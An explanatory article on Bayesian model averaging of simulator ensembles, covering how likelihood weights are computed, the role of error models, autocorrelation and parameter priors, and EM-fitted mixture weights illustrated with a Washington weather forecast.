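# Bayesian model averaging of simulator ensembles: likelihood weights and the stationarity assumption

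## Simulators, ensembles and Bayes' rule for models

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) combines forecasts from several competing models, weighting each model by the probability, given past observations, that it is the right one. Statisticians developed the method for regressions and other statistical models. Since the 2000s, weather forecasters, hydrologists, climate scientists and nuclear physicists have applied it to simulators, which are computer programs that produce a system's behaviour from equations or rules. Because the weights come from past observations and the forecasts are usually about the future, the method relies on the simulators that were more accurate in the past remaining so. Forecasters can check this within a day when predicting tomorrow's temperature, but they can't check it in time to matter when predicting the climate of the 2090s.

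### Why one system has several simulators

A simulator takes inputs and returns outputs that represent properties of the real system. MUCM's *Definition of Term*, a page in a toolkit for analysing such programs, gives the example of a nuclear reactor simulator, whose inputs describe the reactor's design and fuel and whose outputs might include the heat it produces. Some inputs are settings that the user knows, while others are poorly measured constants that have to be estimated from data, so two teams using the same equations can arrive at different values.

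The teams often use different equations too. Spence, Blanchard and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-model ensembles for ecosystem prediction*, ran five simulators of marine ecosystems to see how quickly various signs of ecological health would recover after a 41% cut in fishing mortality. One simulator tracks groups of species, while another tracks the major species individually and treats everything else as background food. Only two produced a recovery time for seabirds and mammals, 21.5 and 73.4 years. Four produced one for the proportion of large fish, ranging from 4.7 to 8.9 years. Building more simulators does not necessarily settle such disagreements. Duan (2006) observed that hydrologists have put tremendous resources into new river-flow models, yet no one can convincingly claim that any one is superior to the rest.

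A set of simulators that forecast the same quantity is an ensemble, and so is a set of runs of one simulator. The spread of an ensemble can understate the uncertainty in its forecast, so outputs that run from 4.7 to 8.9 years do not mean that the truth probably lies in that range. Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues (2005), in *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles*, checked the spread of a University of Washington weather ensemble of five runs of one simulator, each started from a different forecasting centre's estimate of the current atmosphere. If the five runs were fair draws from the true range of possibilities, the observed value would be like a sixth draw, equally likely to take any of six places in the ranking. Four of those places lie between the lowest run and the highest, so the range should hold 66.7% of observations. From January to June 2000, it held 29%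 of them for temperature and 54% for sea-level pressure.

The shortfall arose because the five runs differed in their starting conditions, while the forecast could also be wrong because of the simulator's physics or numerical approximations. An ensemble of separately written simulators varies more of these sources of error. But research groups share ideas, inputs and sometimes developers, so their simulators share biases, and as Spence and colleagues point out, the ensemble is not guaranteed to be centred on reality. The spread alone also doesn't rank the predictions, so it gives a manager no reason to think 21.5 years more likely than 73.4.

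### Bayes' rule applied to models

BMA supplies the ranking from past observations. Write $M_1, \dots, M_K$ for the candidates and $D$ for the observations. The prior $p(M_k)$ is the probability someone gives to candidate $k$ before looking at $D$. It may rest on earlier work or on judgement, and many analysts just make the priors equal. The likelihood $p(D \mid M_k)$ is the probability of those observations if candidate $k$ is right. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability of the candidate once the observations are in:

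$$p(M_k \mid D) \propto p(D \mid M_k)\,p(M_k).$$

Dividing each product by the sum of all $K$ products makes the posteriors add up to one, and the result is the candidate's likelihood weight. The forecast for a new quantity $y$ is then

$$p(y \mid D) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(y \mid M_k, D)\,p(M_k \mid D).$$

Suppose two candidate models of a river have equal priors, and the past record has likelihood 0.03 under the first and 0.01 under the second. Their weights are then 0.75 and 0.25. If the chance of a flood next spring is 20% under the first model and 60% under the second, the BMA forecast is 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 60%, or 30%. Using only the higher-weighted model would give a forecast of 20%.

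The sum averages the simulators' probability distributions rather than their outputs. If one simulator's distribution is narrowly centred on 10 degrees and another's on 20, the mixture has a peak at each, and 15 degrees may be quite improbable.

When a simulator has uncertain parameters $\theta$, its likelihood has to take account of all the values they might have. Nuclear TALENT's *Bayesian model averaging*, a teaching text for nuclear physicists, writes this as

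$$p(D \mid M_k) = \int p(D \mid M_k, \theta)\,p(\theta \mid M_k)\,d\theta,$$

an average of the fit over every parameter setting, with each setting counted according to how plausible it looked beforehand. Someone who only wants to estimate the parameters of a single simulator can ignore this quantity, since it is a constant in that calculation. It starts to matter when simulators compete.

### The error model

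The meaning of "the probability of the observations if candidate $k$ is right" is not obvious for a simulator on its own. Most simulators are deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same outputs. *Model Calibration and Validation From A Statistical Inference Perspective* (2023) extends the point to programs that use random numbers, because they too return the same output once the user fixes the seed of the random-number generator. If the simulator's output is 14.2 degrees and the thermometer reads 14.3, then, taken literally, the simulator gives that reading a probability of zero. Every simulator in the ensemble will miss by some amount, so every likelihood is zero and Bayes' rule cannot weight the simulators.

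The remedy is an error model, a statistical description of how far the observations tend to fall from the simulator's output. Phillips, Furnstahl and colleagues (2020), in *Get on the BAND Wagon*, a proposal for handling uncertainty in nuclear physics, define a candidate as the two together:

$$M_k:\quad y_i = f_k(x_i, \theta_k) + \varepsilon_{i,k}.$$

Here $f_k$ is the simulator, $x_i$ describes the conditions of the $i$-th observation $y_i$, and $\varepsilon_{i,k}$ is the error. The most familiar error model is a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$.

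That choice affects the weight. If a simulator misses one temperature reading by two degrees, the reading has a probability density of 0.054 when $\sigma$ is 1 degree and 0.106 when $\sigma$ is 3 degrees, so the larger $\sigma$ nearly doubles the simulator's likelihood. If the simulator matches the reading exactly, the smaller $\sigma$ gives the higher density, 0.399 against 0.133. Bayes' rule therefore weights the pair of simulator and error model, and a low weight may be due to either one. Testing has the same limit, and MUCM's *Meta-pages*, the toolkit's tutorial, describes validation as something one can do to a model combined with a description of its uncertainty.

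The error includes at least measurement noise and discrepancy, the systematic difference between the simulator's output and the real system, which would remain even with perfect instruments. Wilkinson and Lanyon (2023), in *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models*, warn that analysts who leave discrepancy out often get overconfident or physically implausible parameter values. They may also find that two datasets from different conditions yield incompatible values for what should be one physical constant. Including discrepancy creates a different problem. For any parameter setting, some discrepancy function will make the output match the data, so if the function is flexible enough, the analyst's prior assumptions determine the answer.

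In practice, all the candidates must also be evaluated against the same observations. Ecosystem modellers have often fitted their simulators to different data. Spence and colleagues note that the likelihoods then cannot be compared, and people use ad hoc weights instead.

### One right candidate, and it is in the set

The mixture formula is the law of total probability, which holds only if the cases are mutually exclusive and exhaustive. For models, this means that exactly one of the $K$ candidates is right.

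Statisticians call a list of candidate models "M-closed" if it contains the right one and "M-open" if it is known to lack it. Lists of simulators are nearly always M-open, since nobody believes that a climate or nuclear model is an exact copy of nature. The weights can still be calculated, and they will sum to one even if every simulator is poor. Olson, An and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *Accounting for skill in trend, variability, and autocorrelation facilitates better multi-model projections* that making the weights sum to one confines probability to the available models. A weight of 0.9 therefore means a 90% probability on the assumption that one of these candidates is right.

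More data does not solve this problem. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of work on the subject, describes how one weight tends to one as observations accumulate, whether or not any candidate is true. That weight belongs to the candidate whose distribution is closest to the process that generated the data, but it can still be a poor match and need not be the most useful candidate. *Black Box Variational Bayesian Model Averaging* (2021) gives the example of a mediocre model competing with one that is perfect almost everywhere but badly wrong at a single point. BMA will typically choose the mediocre model, because the likelihood is a product over observations and one extremely improbable observation can make the whole product very small. The same paper points to a logical tension in interpreting the weights as the probability that each model is true while knowing that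 none of them is.

Exclusiveness fails in a different way, when several models are nearly the same. *Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021) gives a hypothetical example of ten models, nine of which rest on nearly identical physics without the analyst knowing it. If the priors are equal and all ten fit about equally well, the nine near-copies together get 90% of the weight and the one independent model gets 10%. The forecast therefore weights two equally supported ideas nine to one. Research groups share a lot of code and thinking, so this is a realistic worry for any ensemble assembled from whatever simulators existed.

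Raftery and colleagues weakened the requirement that one model be true when they applied BMA to weather simulators. They assumed instead that one member of the ensemble is the best, though nobody knows which, and that each member's weight is the probability that it is the best. This assumption is easier to believe, but it leaves open what happens if the best member changes.

### From regressions to simulators

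The idea had been around for decades by then. *A brief overview of Bayesian Model Averaging*, a set of lecture slides by Sroka, Lee and colleagues (2006), dates the basic paradigm to 1978, the year the economist Edward Leamer published *Specification Searches*. In *Who Inspired the Leamer-Rosenthal Prizes?*, Leamer traces his interest to his years as a graduate student at the University of Michigan, from 1967 to 1970. Economists there were building a large model of the economy in the basement, but the econometric theory they taught on the top floor bore little relation to that work.

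Leamer worried that researchers tried many specifications and then reported the last one as if it were the only one. In an experiment described in *Specification Uncertainty and Model Averaging* (1997), the usual ways of picking a regression by fit, applied to random data, gave nominal p-values below 0.01 where the true value was 0.50. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999) extended the criticism to model selection in general in *Bayesian model averaging*, a tutorial that became a standard reference. They argued that analysts select a model, proceed as if it had generated the data, and end up overconfident. In their examples, averaging improved predictions of data that the models had not seen. A published comment on the tutorial questioned the size of the gain. In a study of liver disease, the patients whom BMA put in the high-risk group had a death rate of 81%, against 75% and 72% for the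 high-risk groups chosen by two methods that select a single model, with standard errors of 5 or 6 points on each figure.

Adrian Raftery, who co-wrote the tutorial, then led the 2005 work that extended BMA from statistical models to simulators. That work kept the mixture formula but chose the weights that made the combined forecast fit recent weather best, instead of applying Bayes' rule to each candidate separately. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), a survey of probabilistic forecasting, still presents BMA in the 2005 form.

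### Three periods and two meanings of "calibration"

Forecasting with these methods involves up to three periods. The calibration period, which weather forecasters tend to call the training period, provides the observations $D$ used to set the weights. The validation period is a later or different period whose observations the analyst holds back to compare with the forecast. The projection period is in the future. A hydrologist might set weights on river flows from 1960 to 1990, check them on flows from 1991 to 2010, and then forecast the 2050s.

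"Calibration" here means fitting something to data, which is also how Wilkinson and Lanyon use the word for a simulator's parameters. Forecasters also use it in a second sense. Raftery and colleagues call a forecast calibrated if events given probability $P$ happen a proportion $P$ of the time in the long run, and *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) similarly defines calibration as statistical consistency between forecasts and observations. For intervals, this property is called coverage, and a 90% interval with good coverage contains the truth in 90% of cases. An interval wide enough to reflect decades of weather records will have good coverage but be little help in forecasting a particular day, so forecasters want the narrowest intervals that keep good coverage. A simulator can fit its calibration period closely and still have very poor coverage afterwards.

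The mixture formula multiplies a weight $p(M_k \mid D)$, computed from the calibration period, by a forecast $p(y \mid M_k, D)$ for another period. This is where the stationarity assumption enters, because the formula treats each model's performance relative to the others as the same in both periods. Bayes' rule does not justify that assumption, and IMMM-SFA's *Uncertainty Quantification*, a guide from a modelling research project, cautions that consistency with past observations does not guarantee skilful projections.

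## How past errors become a posterior weight

An analyst computes a simulator's likelihood weight from its errors over the calibration period. The error of simulator $k$ on observation $y_i$ is $e_{i,k} = f_k(x_i) - y_i$, where $f_k(x_i)$ is the simulator's output for the same time and place. The error model, usually a normal distribution with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for every simulator, then assigns each error a probability density. Most applications also assume that the errors are independent, meaning that Monday's error carries no information about Tuesday's.

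### The Gaussian weight formula

Under these assumptions, the density of one observation is

$$p(y_i \mid M_k) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\exp\left(-\frac{e_{i,k}^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Independence means that the likelihood of all $n$ observations is the product of $n$ such terms. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the errors enter only through the sum of their squares, $\mathrm{SSE}_k = \sum_i e_{i,k}^2$:

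$$p(D \mid M_k) = (2\pi\sigma^2)^{-n/2}\exp\left(-\frac{\mathrm{SSE}_k}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The factor in front is the same for every simulator and cancels when the weights are made to sum to one. With equal priors, then, the weight is

$$w_k \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\mathrm{SSE}_k}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Suppose two simulators predict daily temperature. The first has errors that average zero and a root-mean-square error (RMSE, the square root of SSE divided by $n$) of 1.0 degree. The second has the same errors plus a warm bias of about 0.46 degrees, which raises its RMSE to 1.1. If $\sigma$ is 1 degree and the priors are equal, 30 observations give SSEs of 30 and 36.3. The second simulator's likelihood is then $\exp(-6.3/2)$, or 0.043, times the first's, so the posterior weights are 0.96 and 0.04.

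Most people would call simulators with RMSEs of 1.0 and 1.1 degrees about equally good, so a weight of 0.96 for the first already looks rather decisive. With 300 observations and the same RMSEs, the difference between the SSEs is 63 instead of 6.3, and the second simulator's weight falls to about 2 in $10^{14}$, because ten times as much data raises the likelihood ratio to its tenth power.

Hydrologists still use the formula in roughly this form. In *Multi-Model Ensemble and Reservoir Computing for River Discharge Prediction in Ungauged Basins*, Funato and Sawada (2025) weighted 43 river-flow models in each of 87 Japanese basins by the Gaussian likelihood of their squared errors over eight years of daily flows. They then corrected the weighted average with machine learning.

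Other rules turn squared errors into weights too. *On combining climate models into weighted ensembles* (Grusdt, Perrette and Robinson, 2026) points out that these rules all rank the simulators in the same order and differ only in how far apart they set the weights. One rule makes each weight proportional to the inverse of the mean squared error (MSE), which gives the two temperature simulators weights of 0.55 and 0.45 however long the record is. ClimWIP, a weighting scheme for climate models, uses $\exp(-\mathrm{MSE}/\sigma_D^2)$, which also gives 0.55 and 0.45 when $\sigma_D$ is 1 degree.

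The ClimWIP rule is the Gaussian formula with the mean of the squared errors in place of their sum, so its weights don't become more concentrated on the best-fitting simulators as the record grows. To get the same weights from the Gaussian formula with 300 observations, one would have to set $\sigma$ to about 12 degrees, and nobody believes the simulators typically miss by that much. ClimWIP's users instead choose $\sigma_D$ by tests that treat each simulator in turn as the truth, and the resulting weights are harder to interpret as probabilities.

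### What sigma should include

If $\sigma$ is 2 degrees instead of 1, the same simulators, with the same errors on the same 30 observations, get weights of 0.69 and 0.31. If $\sigma$ is 0.1 degrees, which is plausible for a decent thermometer, the second simulator's weight is about 2 in $10^{137}$.

It matters whether $\sigma$ describes the instrument alone or also the simulator's discrepancy. Schöniger (2016), in *Bayesian Assessment of Conceptual Uncertainty in Hydrosystem Modeling*, argues that the likelihood should describe only measurement noise, and that discrepancy should go into the simulator as an extra error term with adjustable parameters. The analyst can then use the data to update that term and carry it over into forecasts, whereas an error included in the likelihood only controls how strongly the data affect the weights. Schöniger concedes that where simulator errors are much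 larger than instrument errors, a likelihood restricted to measurement noise rejects practically every simulator, and that as of 2016 nobody had built explicit discrepancy terms into BMA in the way the argument requires.

An alternative is to estimate $\sigma$ from the data. If each simulator gets the value that maximizes its likelihood, which is its own RMSE, the likelihood becomes proportional to $\mathrm{RMSE}^{-n}$. With 30 observations, the weights are 0.95 and 0.05. With 300, the second simulator's weight is about $4 \times 10^{-13}$, so estimating $\sigma$ barely helps.

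Grusdt and colleagues, by contrast, expect that estimating the variance would leave the weights nearly equal, because the variance would adjust to fit each simulator. They are right when the comparison uses only one distance per simulator, as in ClimWIP. With $n = 1$, the example gives weights of 0.52 and 0.48. Their argument fails when the likelihood is computed from hundreds of separate errors.

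### Errors that persist

Assuming that errors are independent usually distorts the weights more than choosing $\sigma$ poorly. A simulator that is too warm today will probably be too warm tomorrow, because the same weather system or faulty process persists. Ten warm errors in a row may then provide little more evidence than one, but the Gaussian formula treats them as ten independent errors.

A common measure of this persistence is the lag-1 autocorrelation $\rho$, the correlation between each error and the one before it. If the correlation fades steadily with time, so that errors two days apart have correlation $\rho^2$ and so on, the number of effectively independent observations is roughly

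$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

With 300 observations and $\rho$ of 0.8, this effective sample size is about 33. Replacing 300 with 33 in the temperature example gives weights of 0.97 and 0.03, close to what 30 independent observations gave. Using $\rho = 0.8$ instead of $\rho = 0$ raises the second simulator's weight by a factor of more than a trillion.

The shortcut works here because the simulators differ by a lasting offset, which persistent errors make hard to measure. It can fail when simulators differ in other ways. Suppose the second simulator had no offset, but its errors were 10% larger than the first's every day and just as persistent. A full likelihood for correlated errors would give it a weight of 2 in $10^{14}$, the same as the independent formula. Each day's error contains a part that the previous day's error didn't predict, and 300 of those parts are good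 evidence about how large the errors are. When practical, an analyst should therefore use the full likelihood, with the correlations between all pairs of errors in a covariance matrix, and keep the effective sample size as a rough check.

Groundwater modellers had repeatedly found that the best model received close to 100% of the weight, which neither the data nor their knowledge of the site could justify. Lu and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of error covariance structure on estimation of model averaging weights*, traced the problem to likelihoods that used only the covariance of the measurement errors. They instead estimated the covariance of the total error, which combines measurement and model error. Their procedure fits each model, estimates the correlation over time from the residuals, refits the model with that correlation, and repeats.

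They tested this on artificial data and then on laboratory experiments with uranium moving through columns, using several competing models of the chemistry. The total errors were correlated in time because the models were wrong in persistent ways. Once the likelihood accounted for this correlation, the best model no longer received all the weight. Forecasts from the individual models and from their average also improved, which is better evidence for the change than the more even weights are.

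Schöniger reached a similar diagnosis by comparing two versions of one river model that differed slightly in how they represented the soil. With nine years of daily flows on the river Fils in southwest Germany, one version received nearly all the weight. Some earlier authors had blamed such results on the approximations used to compute the weights. Schöniger computed them by brute force and got the same result, so the cause had to be the likelihood and its assumption of uncorrelated errors.

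Nine years contain about 3,290 days. If the daily errors are treated as independent and $\sigma$ is about the size of the typical error, a simulator whose RMSE is 0.14% higher than its rival's gets only 1% of the weight. A hydrologist would probably not drop a river model over so small a difference.

Some climate work treats the autocorrelation and standard deviation of short-term errors as unknown. Olson and colleagues model these errors as a lag-1 process and average the likelihood over a range of values for both parameters, so the weights reflect some of the uncertainty about them.

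### How much the weights owe to chance

Even when $\sigma$ and the correlations are correct, the weights depend on measurement noise in the observations, so a second set of readings from the same thermometers would produce different weights. BMA gives the weight of 0.96 without a margin of error.

Suppose that in the temperature example the $\sigma$ of 1 degree is all instrument noise, and that someone repeats the 30 readings with fresh noise of that size. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio was 3.15, and the new noise shifts it with a standard deviation of 2.5. A shift of one standard deviation lowers the first simulator's weight to 0.65 or raises it to more than 0.99. The second simulator gets the larger weight in about one repetition in ten.

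The original likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor, was 23 to 1. On a widely used scale by Harold Jeffreys, a Bayes factor between 10 and 100 counts as "strong" evidence.

Schöniger ran this kind of test on four crop models of a wheat field in southwest Germany. The data were eight measurements of leaf area over one growing season, with error sizes taken from repeated measurements in the field. Schöniger added fresh random noise of that size to the eight values, recomputed all four weights, and did this 10,000 times. On average CERES came first, SPASS second, SUCROS third and GECROS last, but the ranges overlapped so much that SPASS could come first and CERES could fall below SUCROS. Only GECROS had a stable rank, with a mean weight of 0.01. A single set of measurements would have given one ranking, with no sign that most of it could change.

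The study also repeated the exercise with half and with double the measurement variance. Halving it moved the average weights further apart and doubling it moved them closer together, as the formula predicts. Eight observations is a very short record, so these results are probably at the unstable end of the range. A long record makes the ranking more stable, but it also means that any mistake about $\sigma$ or the correlations distorts the weights more.

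In the same experiment, Schöniger also scored each model against a hypothetical perfect one that misses the data only through measurement noise, a check the weights can't provide. For about half of the 10,000 data sets, the evidence against even CERES, which led the ensemble comfortably, was "decisive" on Jeffreys's scale, meaning a Bayes factor above 100.

### Simulators with adjustable parameters

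So far each simulator has had one fixed output, but most have parameters to estimate. For these, $p(D \mid M_k)$ is the average introduced in the previous section, the likelihood averaged over parameter settings with the prior as weights. Statisticians call this average the marginal likelihood, and hydrologists often call it the model evidence. It penalises flexibility without a separate penalty term.

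Adding an adjustable offset $\theta$ to the second temperature simulator can cancel its warm bias. When $\theta$ is fitted to the 30 observations, the simulator's RMSE drops to 1.0, the same as the first simulator's. Putting the fitted errors into the Gaussian formula would therefore give each simulator a weight of 0.5. The marginal likelihood instead averages the likelihood over every offset the prior allows, including the many that fit badly. If the prior for $\theta$ is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the adjustable simulator gets a weight of 0.08, compared with 0.04 before the offset was added.

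Widening the prior's standard deviation to 20 degrees cuts the simulator's weight by a factor of nine, to 0.009. The fitted simulator still makes practically the same forecasts, because the 30 observations determine the offset to within about 0.2 degrees under either prior. A prior that hardly matters for estimating a parameter can therefore matter a lot for comparing simulators. A modeller might choose a wide prior just to avoid ruling anything out, and many choose parameter ranges without considering their effect on the simulator's weight.

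Schöniger compares three invented one-parameter models. Replacing a flat prior with a more concentrated one raised one model's marginal likelihood from 0.6 to 1.3. Another model's stayed at 0.2 because its parameter had no effect on the observed quantity. The marginal likelihood therefore penalizes a simulator for the range of predictions it could have made for these data, and counting its parameters can be misleading.

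The most direct way to compute the average is to draw parameter settings at random from the prior, run the simulator for each one, and average the likelihoods. This took between 90,000 and 250,000 runs for each of the four crop models, which is infeasible for a simulator that takes days per run.

Many analysts therefore use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which needs only the best fit. Writing $\hat{L}_k$ for the likelihood at the best-fitting parameters and $d_k$ for the number of parameters,

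$$\mathrm{BIC}_k = -2\log \hat{L}_k + d_k \log n, \qquad w_k \propto \exp(-\mathrm{BIC}_k/2).$$

The formula comes from treating the posterior distribution of the parameters as normal, which becomes more reasonable as data accumulate, and dropping the terms that involve the prior. It divides the likelihood by $\sqrt{n}$ for each parameter. In the temperature example, the adjustable simulator would get a weight of 0.15 whatever the prior for its offset. The exact weights, which depend on that prior, were 0.08 and 0.009.

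In a test case with an exact solution, Schöniger found that the BIC approximation got worse as the priors became less informative, which contradicts the common defence that BIC is fine when prior knowledge is vague. BIC also ranked the two river-model versions in the opposite order to brute-force averaging, although the long record made the correct ranking very clear and all eight other methods got it right. BIC had not done especially badly in the earlier tests, so there had been no warning of this error.

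The penalty for flexibility can also lower the weight of a correct simulator. Schöniger studied this with four models of water moving through a sand-filled tank. The simplest treated the sand as uniform and had one parameter. Another used zones that followed the visible layers, a third interpolated between chosen points, and the most detailed let the sand's properties vary across 12,480 grid cells. Schöniger generated artificial data from each model in turn and checked whether BMA identified that model. When the data came from the most detailed model, the interpolated model still got the largest weight, even with measurements from six pumping tests. A low weight for a complicated simulator may mean only that there isn't yet enough data to justify its complexity.

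The zoned model ranked first every time on the real measurements. Its simplicity might have been the reason, so Schöniger replaced it with a model of almost the same complexity whose zones ignored the layering, and that model ranked last. The original model evidently got its weight because its zones matched the sand layers, at least in this tank, where the modeller could see the layers through the side.

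### Using the same data twice

The marginal likelihood uses each observation once, because it measures how well the simulator predicted the data before anyone fitted it. As a shortcut, analysts often tune the parameters to the calibration data, then put the tuned simulator's errors on the same data into the Gaussian formula. This uses the data twice and removes the penalty for flexibility, which is how the adjustable temperature simulator could have reached 0.5.

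The distortion gets worse with more parameters. A parameter with no real bearing on the system can still fit some of the noise, and in simple cases it lowers the SSE by about $\sigma^2$ on average, which multiplies the likelihood by $e^{1/2}$, or 1.65. Ten such parameters multiply it by about 150, so if two simulators are otherwise equally good, the one with the ten extra parameters would typically get more than 99% of the weight.

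Schöniger gives two legitimate options: compare the simulators before tuning, using their priors, or collect new data for the weights after tuning. Splitting the existing record into one part for tuning and another for weighting is nearly equivalent to the second option, but leaves a shorter record for each. Funato and Sawada avoided the problem by leaving all 43 river-flow models at their default settings. Since each model had only one setting, they also didn't need to integrate over parameters.

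None of these options deals with tuning done before the analysis began. Climate model developers have had the historical temperature record for decades and have kept the versions that matched it, so there are no untuned models to go back to. Olson and colleagues therefore depart from Bayesian practice by setting the size of the models' long-term discrepancy from coverage in tests among the simulators, rather than estimating it from how well the models fit present-day observations. The good fit may reflect overfitting, in which case the estimated discrepancy would be too small and the projections overconfident. Their approach does more to prevent overly narrow forecasts than to correct the ranking of models, since a model tuned harder to the historical record will still tend to match it better.

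### When every simulator is wrong

The likelihood ratio shows why the weights pile up on one candidate as data accumulate, even when all of them are wrong.

Write $p^*$ for the distribution that really produces the observations and $p_k$ for the distribution that candidate $k$ gives them. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from $p^*$ to $p_k$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, p_k) = \int p^*(y)\,\log\frac{p^*(y)}{p_k(y)}\,dy.$$

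This is the average, over the outcomes that really occur, of how much more probable the truth makes them than the candidate does, on a logarithmic scale. It is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise. For independent observations made under unchanging conditions, the law of large numbers gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{p(D \mid M_1)}{p(D \mid M_2)} \;\longrightarrow\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, p_2) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, p_1).$$

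The unknown $p^*$ inside the logarithms cancels in the subtraction, so we don't need to know it. If the first candidate is closer to the truth, the right-hand side is a positive number $c$, and the likelihood ratio grows roughly like $e^{cn}$. The closer candidate's weight therefore tends to one, even if its divergence from the truth is large.

With Gaussian errors and a common $\sigma$, $c$ is the difference between the two mean squared errors divided by $2\sigma^2$. For the two temperature simulators, $c$ is 0.105, so the odds in favour of the first simulator double about every seven independent observations. The odds would double at the same rate if both simulators were useless, with mean squared errors of 100 and 100.21 and $\sigma$ still at 1 degree.

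Suppose instead that one simulator always runs 1.0 degree too warm and the other always 1.1 degrees too cold. Averaging their outputs with weights of about 0.52 and 0.48 would remove the bias. But as the record grows, BMA's posterior probability that the warm simulator is the correct one approaches 1, and its forecast approaches a bias of 1.0 degree.

If the second simulator is 1.0 degree too cold, the two are equally far from the truth, but the weights do not settle at a half each because the logarithm of the likelihood ratio follows a random walk. Its typical size grows with the square root of $n$. With $\sigma$ and the measurement noise both at 1 degree and 300 independent observations, its standard deviation is about 35, while a value of 4.6 is enough to give one simulator 99% of the weight. About nine times in ten, one simulator will therefore have more than 99% of the weight purely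 by chance.

"Closest" also refers only to the quantity measured. When Schöniger replaced the leaf-area measurements with 16 weekly averages of evapotranspiration, the water that soil and plants return to the air, CERES lost its lead and SPASS came first in most of the noisy data sets. Neither ranking is wrong, but someone forecasting how much water drains through the soil has to decide which is relevant, and the weights don't show that. The loss in the example of the warm and cold simulators has a more technical remedy, which is to choose the weights by how well the combination forecasts, as stacking and prediction pools do.

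## Fitting the weights to the combined forecast

In many papers on weather, river flow and climate, BMA means choosing the weights that make the combined forecast fit past observations best, as in the 2005 weather work. A simulator's fitted weight depends on what the other simulators already contribute, whereas its likelihood weight depends only on its own errors, apart from the final division that makes the weights sum to one. The two methods can therefore give the same ensemble very different weights, although both sets are called "BMA weights".

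### A density around each forecast

To combine the five runs of the Washington weather ensemble, Raftery and colleagues first correct each run for bias by regressing past observations on the run's past forecasts. If run $k$ now forecasts $f_k$, the corrected forecast is $m_k = a_k + b_k f_k$. Around each corrected forecast they put a normal density with standard deviation $\sigma$, the same for every run, and they mix the densities:

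$$p(y \mid f_1, \dots, f_K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, N(y;\, m_k, \sigma^2).$$

A normal density suits temperature and pressure. Precipitation is often exactly zero, so *Beyond Point Forecasts* describes a version for precipitation that assigns positive probability to zero and uses a skewed density for amounts above zero.

The weights and $\sigma$ are the values that maximise the log likelihood of the mixture over the $n$ observations of the calibration period:

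$$\ell(w, \sigma) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, N(y_i;\, m_{i,k}, \sigma^2).$$

To compute likelihood weights, the analyst multiplies each simulator's probabilities over the entire record before comparing simulators, which assumes that a single simulator is right throughout. To fit the weights to the combined forecast, the analyst instead averages the simulators' probabilities for each observation before taking the logarithm, so a different simulator can be best at each place and time. A weight of 0.38 means roughly that the simulator is best in 38% of cases. More data make the estimate of that share more precise but don't push it towards zero or one, just as more tosses of a biased coin don't push its share of heads to 100%.

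The formula still treats errors as independent. Raftery and colleagues doubt that they are, but expect this to matter little because each forecast concerns one quantity at one place. They are partly right, since counting every observation ten times would multiply $\ell$ by ten without moving its maximum, whereas the same mistake would raise a likelihood ratio to its tenth power. But when errors persist, $n$ cases hold less information than $n$ independent cases would, so the fitted weights are more uncertain than they appear.

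### The two steps of the fit

The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm searches for the maximum iteratively, because no formula gives it directly. If we knew which run was best in each past case, we could estimate the weights by counting how often each run was best. Since we don't, EM alternates between two easy calculations: estimating the probability that each run was best in each case, and using those probabilities to update the weights.

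The expectation step takes the current weights and $\sigma$ and computes the probability that run $k$ was the best one for observation $i$:

$$z_{i,k} = \frac{w_k\, N(y_i;\, m_{i,k}, \sigma^2)}{\sum_{j} w_j\, N(y_i;\, m_{i,j}, \sigma^2)}.$$

The maximisation step treats these probabilities as fractional counts. Each new weight is the run's average share, and the new variance is the average squared error, with each run's error counted according to its share:

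$$w_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} z_{i,k}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{k} z_{i,k}\,(y_i - m_{i,k})^2.$$

The algorithm repeats both steps until the values change by no more than a small tolerance. The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, but the algorithm can stop at a local maximum, so the result can depend on the starting values. Raftery and colleagues then adjust $\sigma$ to minimise the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The CRPS measures how far a forecast distribution lies from the observation, and it equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number.

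### A forecast for Packwood

On 14 June 2000 the temperature at Packwood, Washington, was 292.6 K, or about 19°C. The table shows the five runs' bias-corrected forecasts, made 48 hours earlier, and their RMSEs over the preceding 25-day calibration period. The first column names the weather analysis that supplied each run's starting conditions.

| Run | Corrected forecast (K) | RMSE (K) | Fitted mixture weight | Likelihood weight |
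|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVN | 285.2 | 3.11 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| ETA | 291.2 | 3.17 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| NGM | 292.4 | 3.22 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| GEM | 290.8 | 3.36 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| NOGAPS | 285.5 | 3.49 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Two runs forecast a temperature near 285 K, and three forecast 291 or 292 K. The mixture therefore has two peaks, with 0.46 of the weight around the lower one and 0.54 around the upper. Its mean is 288.4 K, which no run forecast. The observation was higher than all five forecasts but fell inside the mixture's 90% interval.

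The variance of the mixture has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \sum_{k} w_k\,(m_k - \bar m)^2 + \sigma^2, \qquad \bar m = \sum_k w_k m_k.$$

The first part is the variance between forecasts, which for Packwood was 8.5, or a standard deviation of 2.9 degrees. The second is the variance within each forecast, which remains even if the best run is known. If $\sigma$ was 2.7 degrees, roughly what the method's average interval width implies, the total standard deviation for Packwood was 4.0 degrees, and it would have been 2.7 on a day when all five runs agreed. The raw ensemble's spread reflects only the first part, which is why, in the Washington ensemble, wider spread went with larger errors even though the spread was much too narrow overall.

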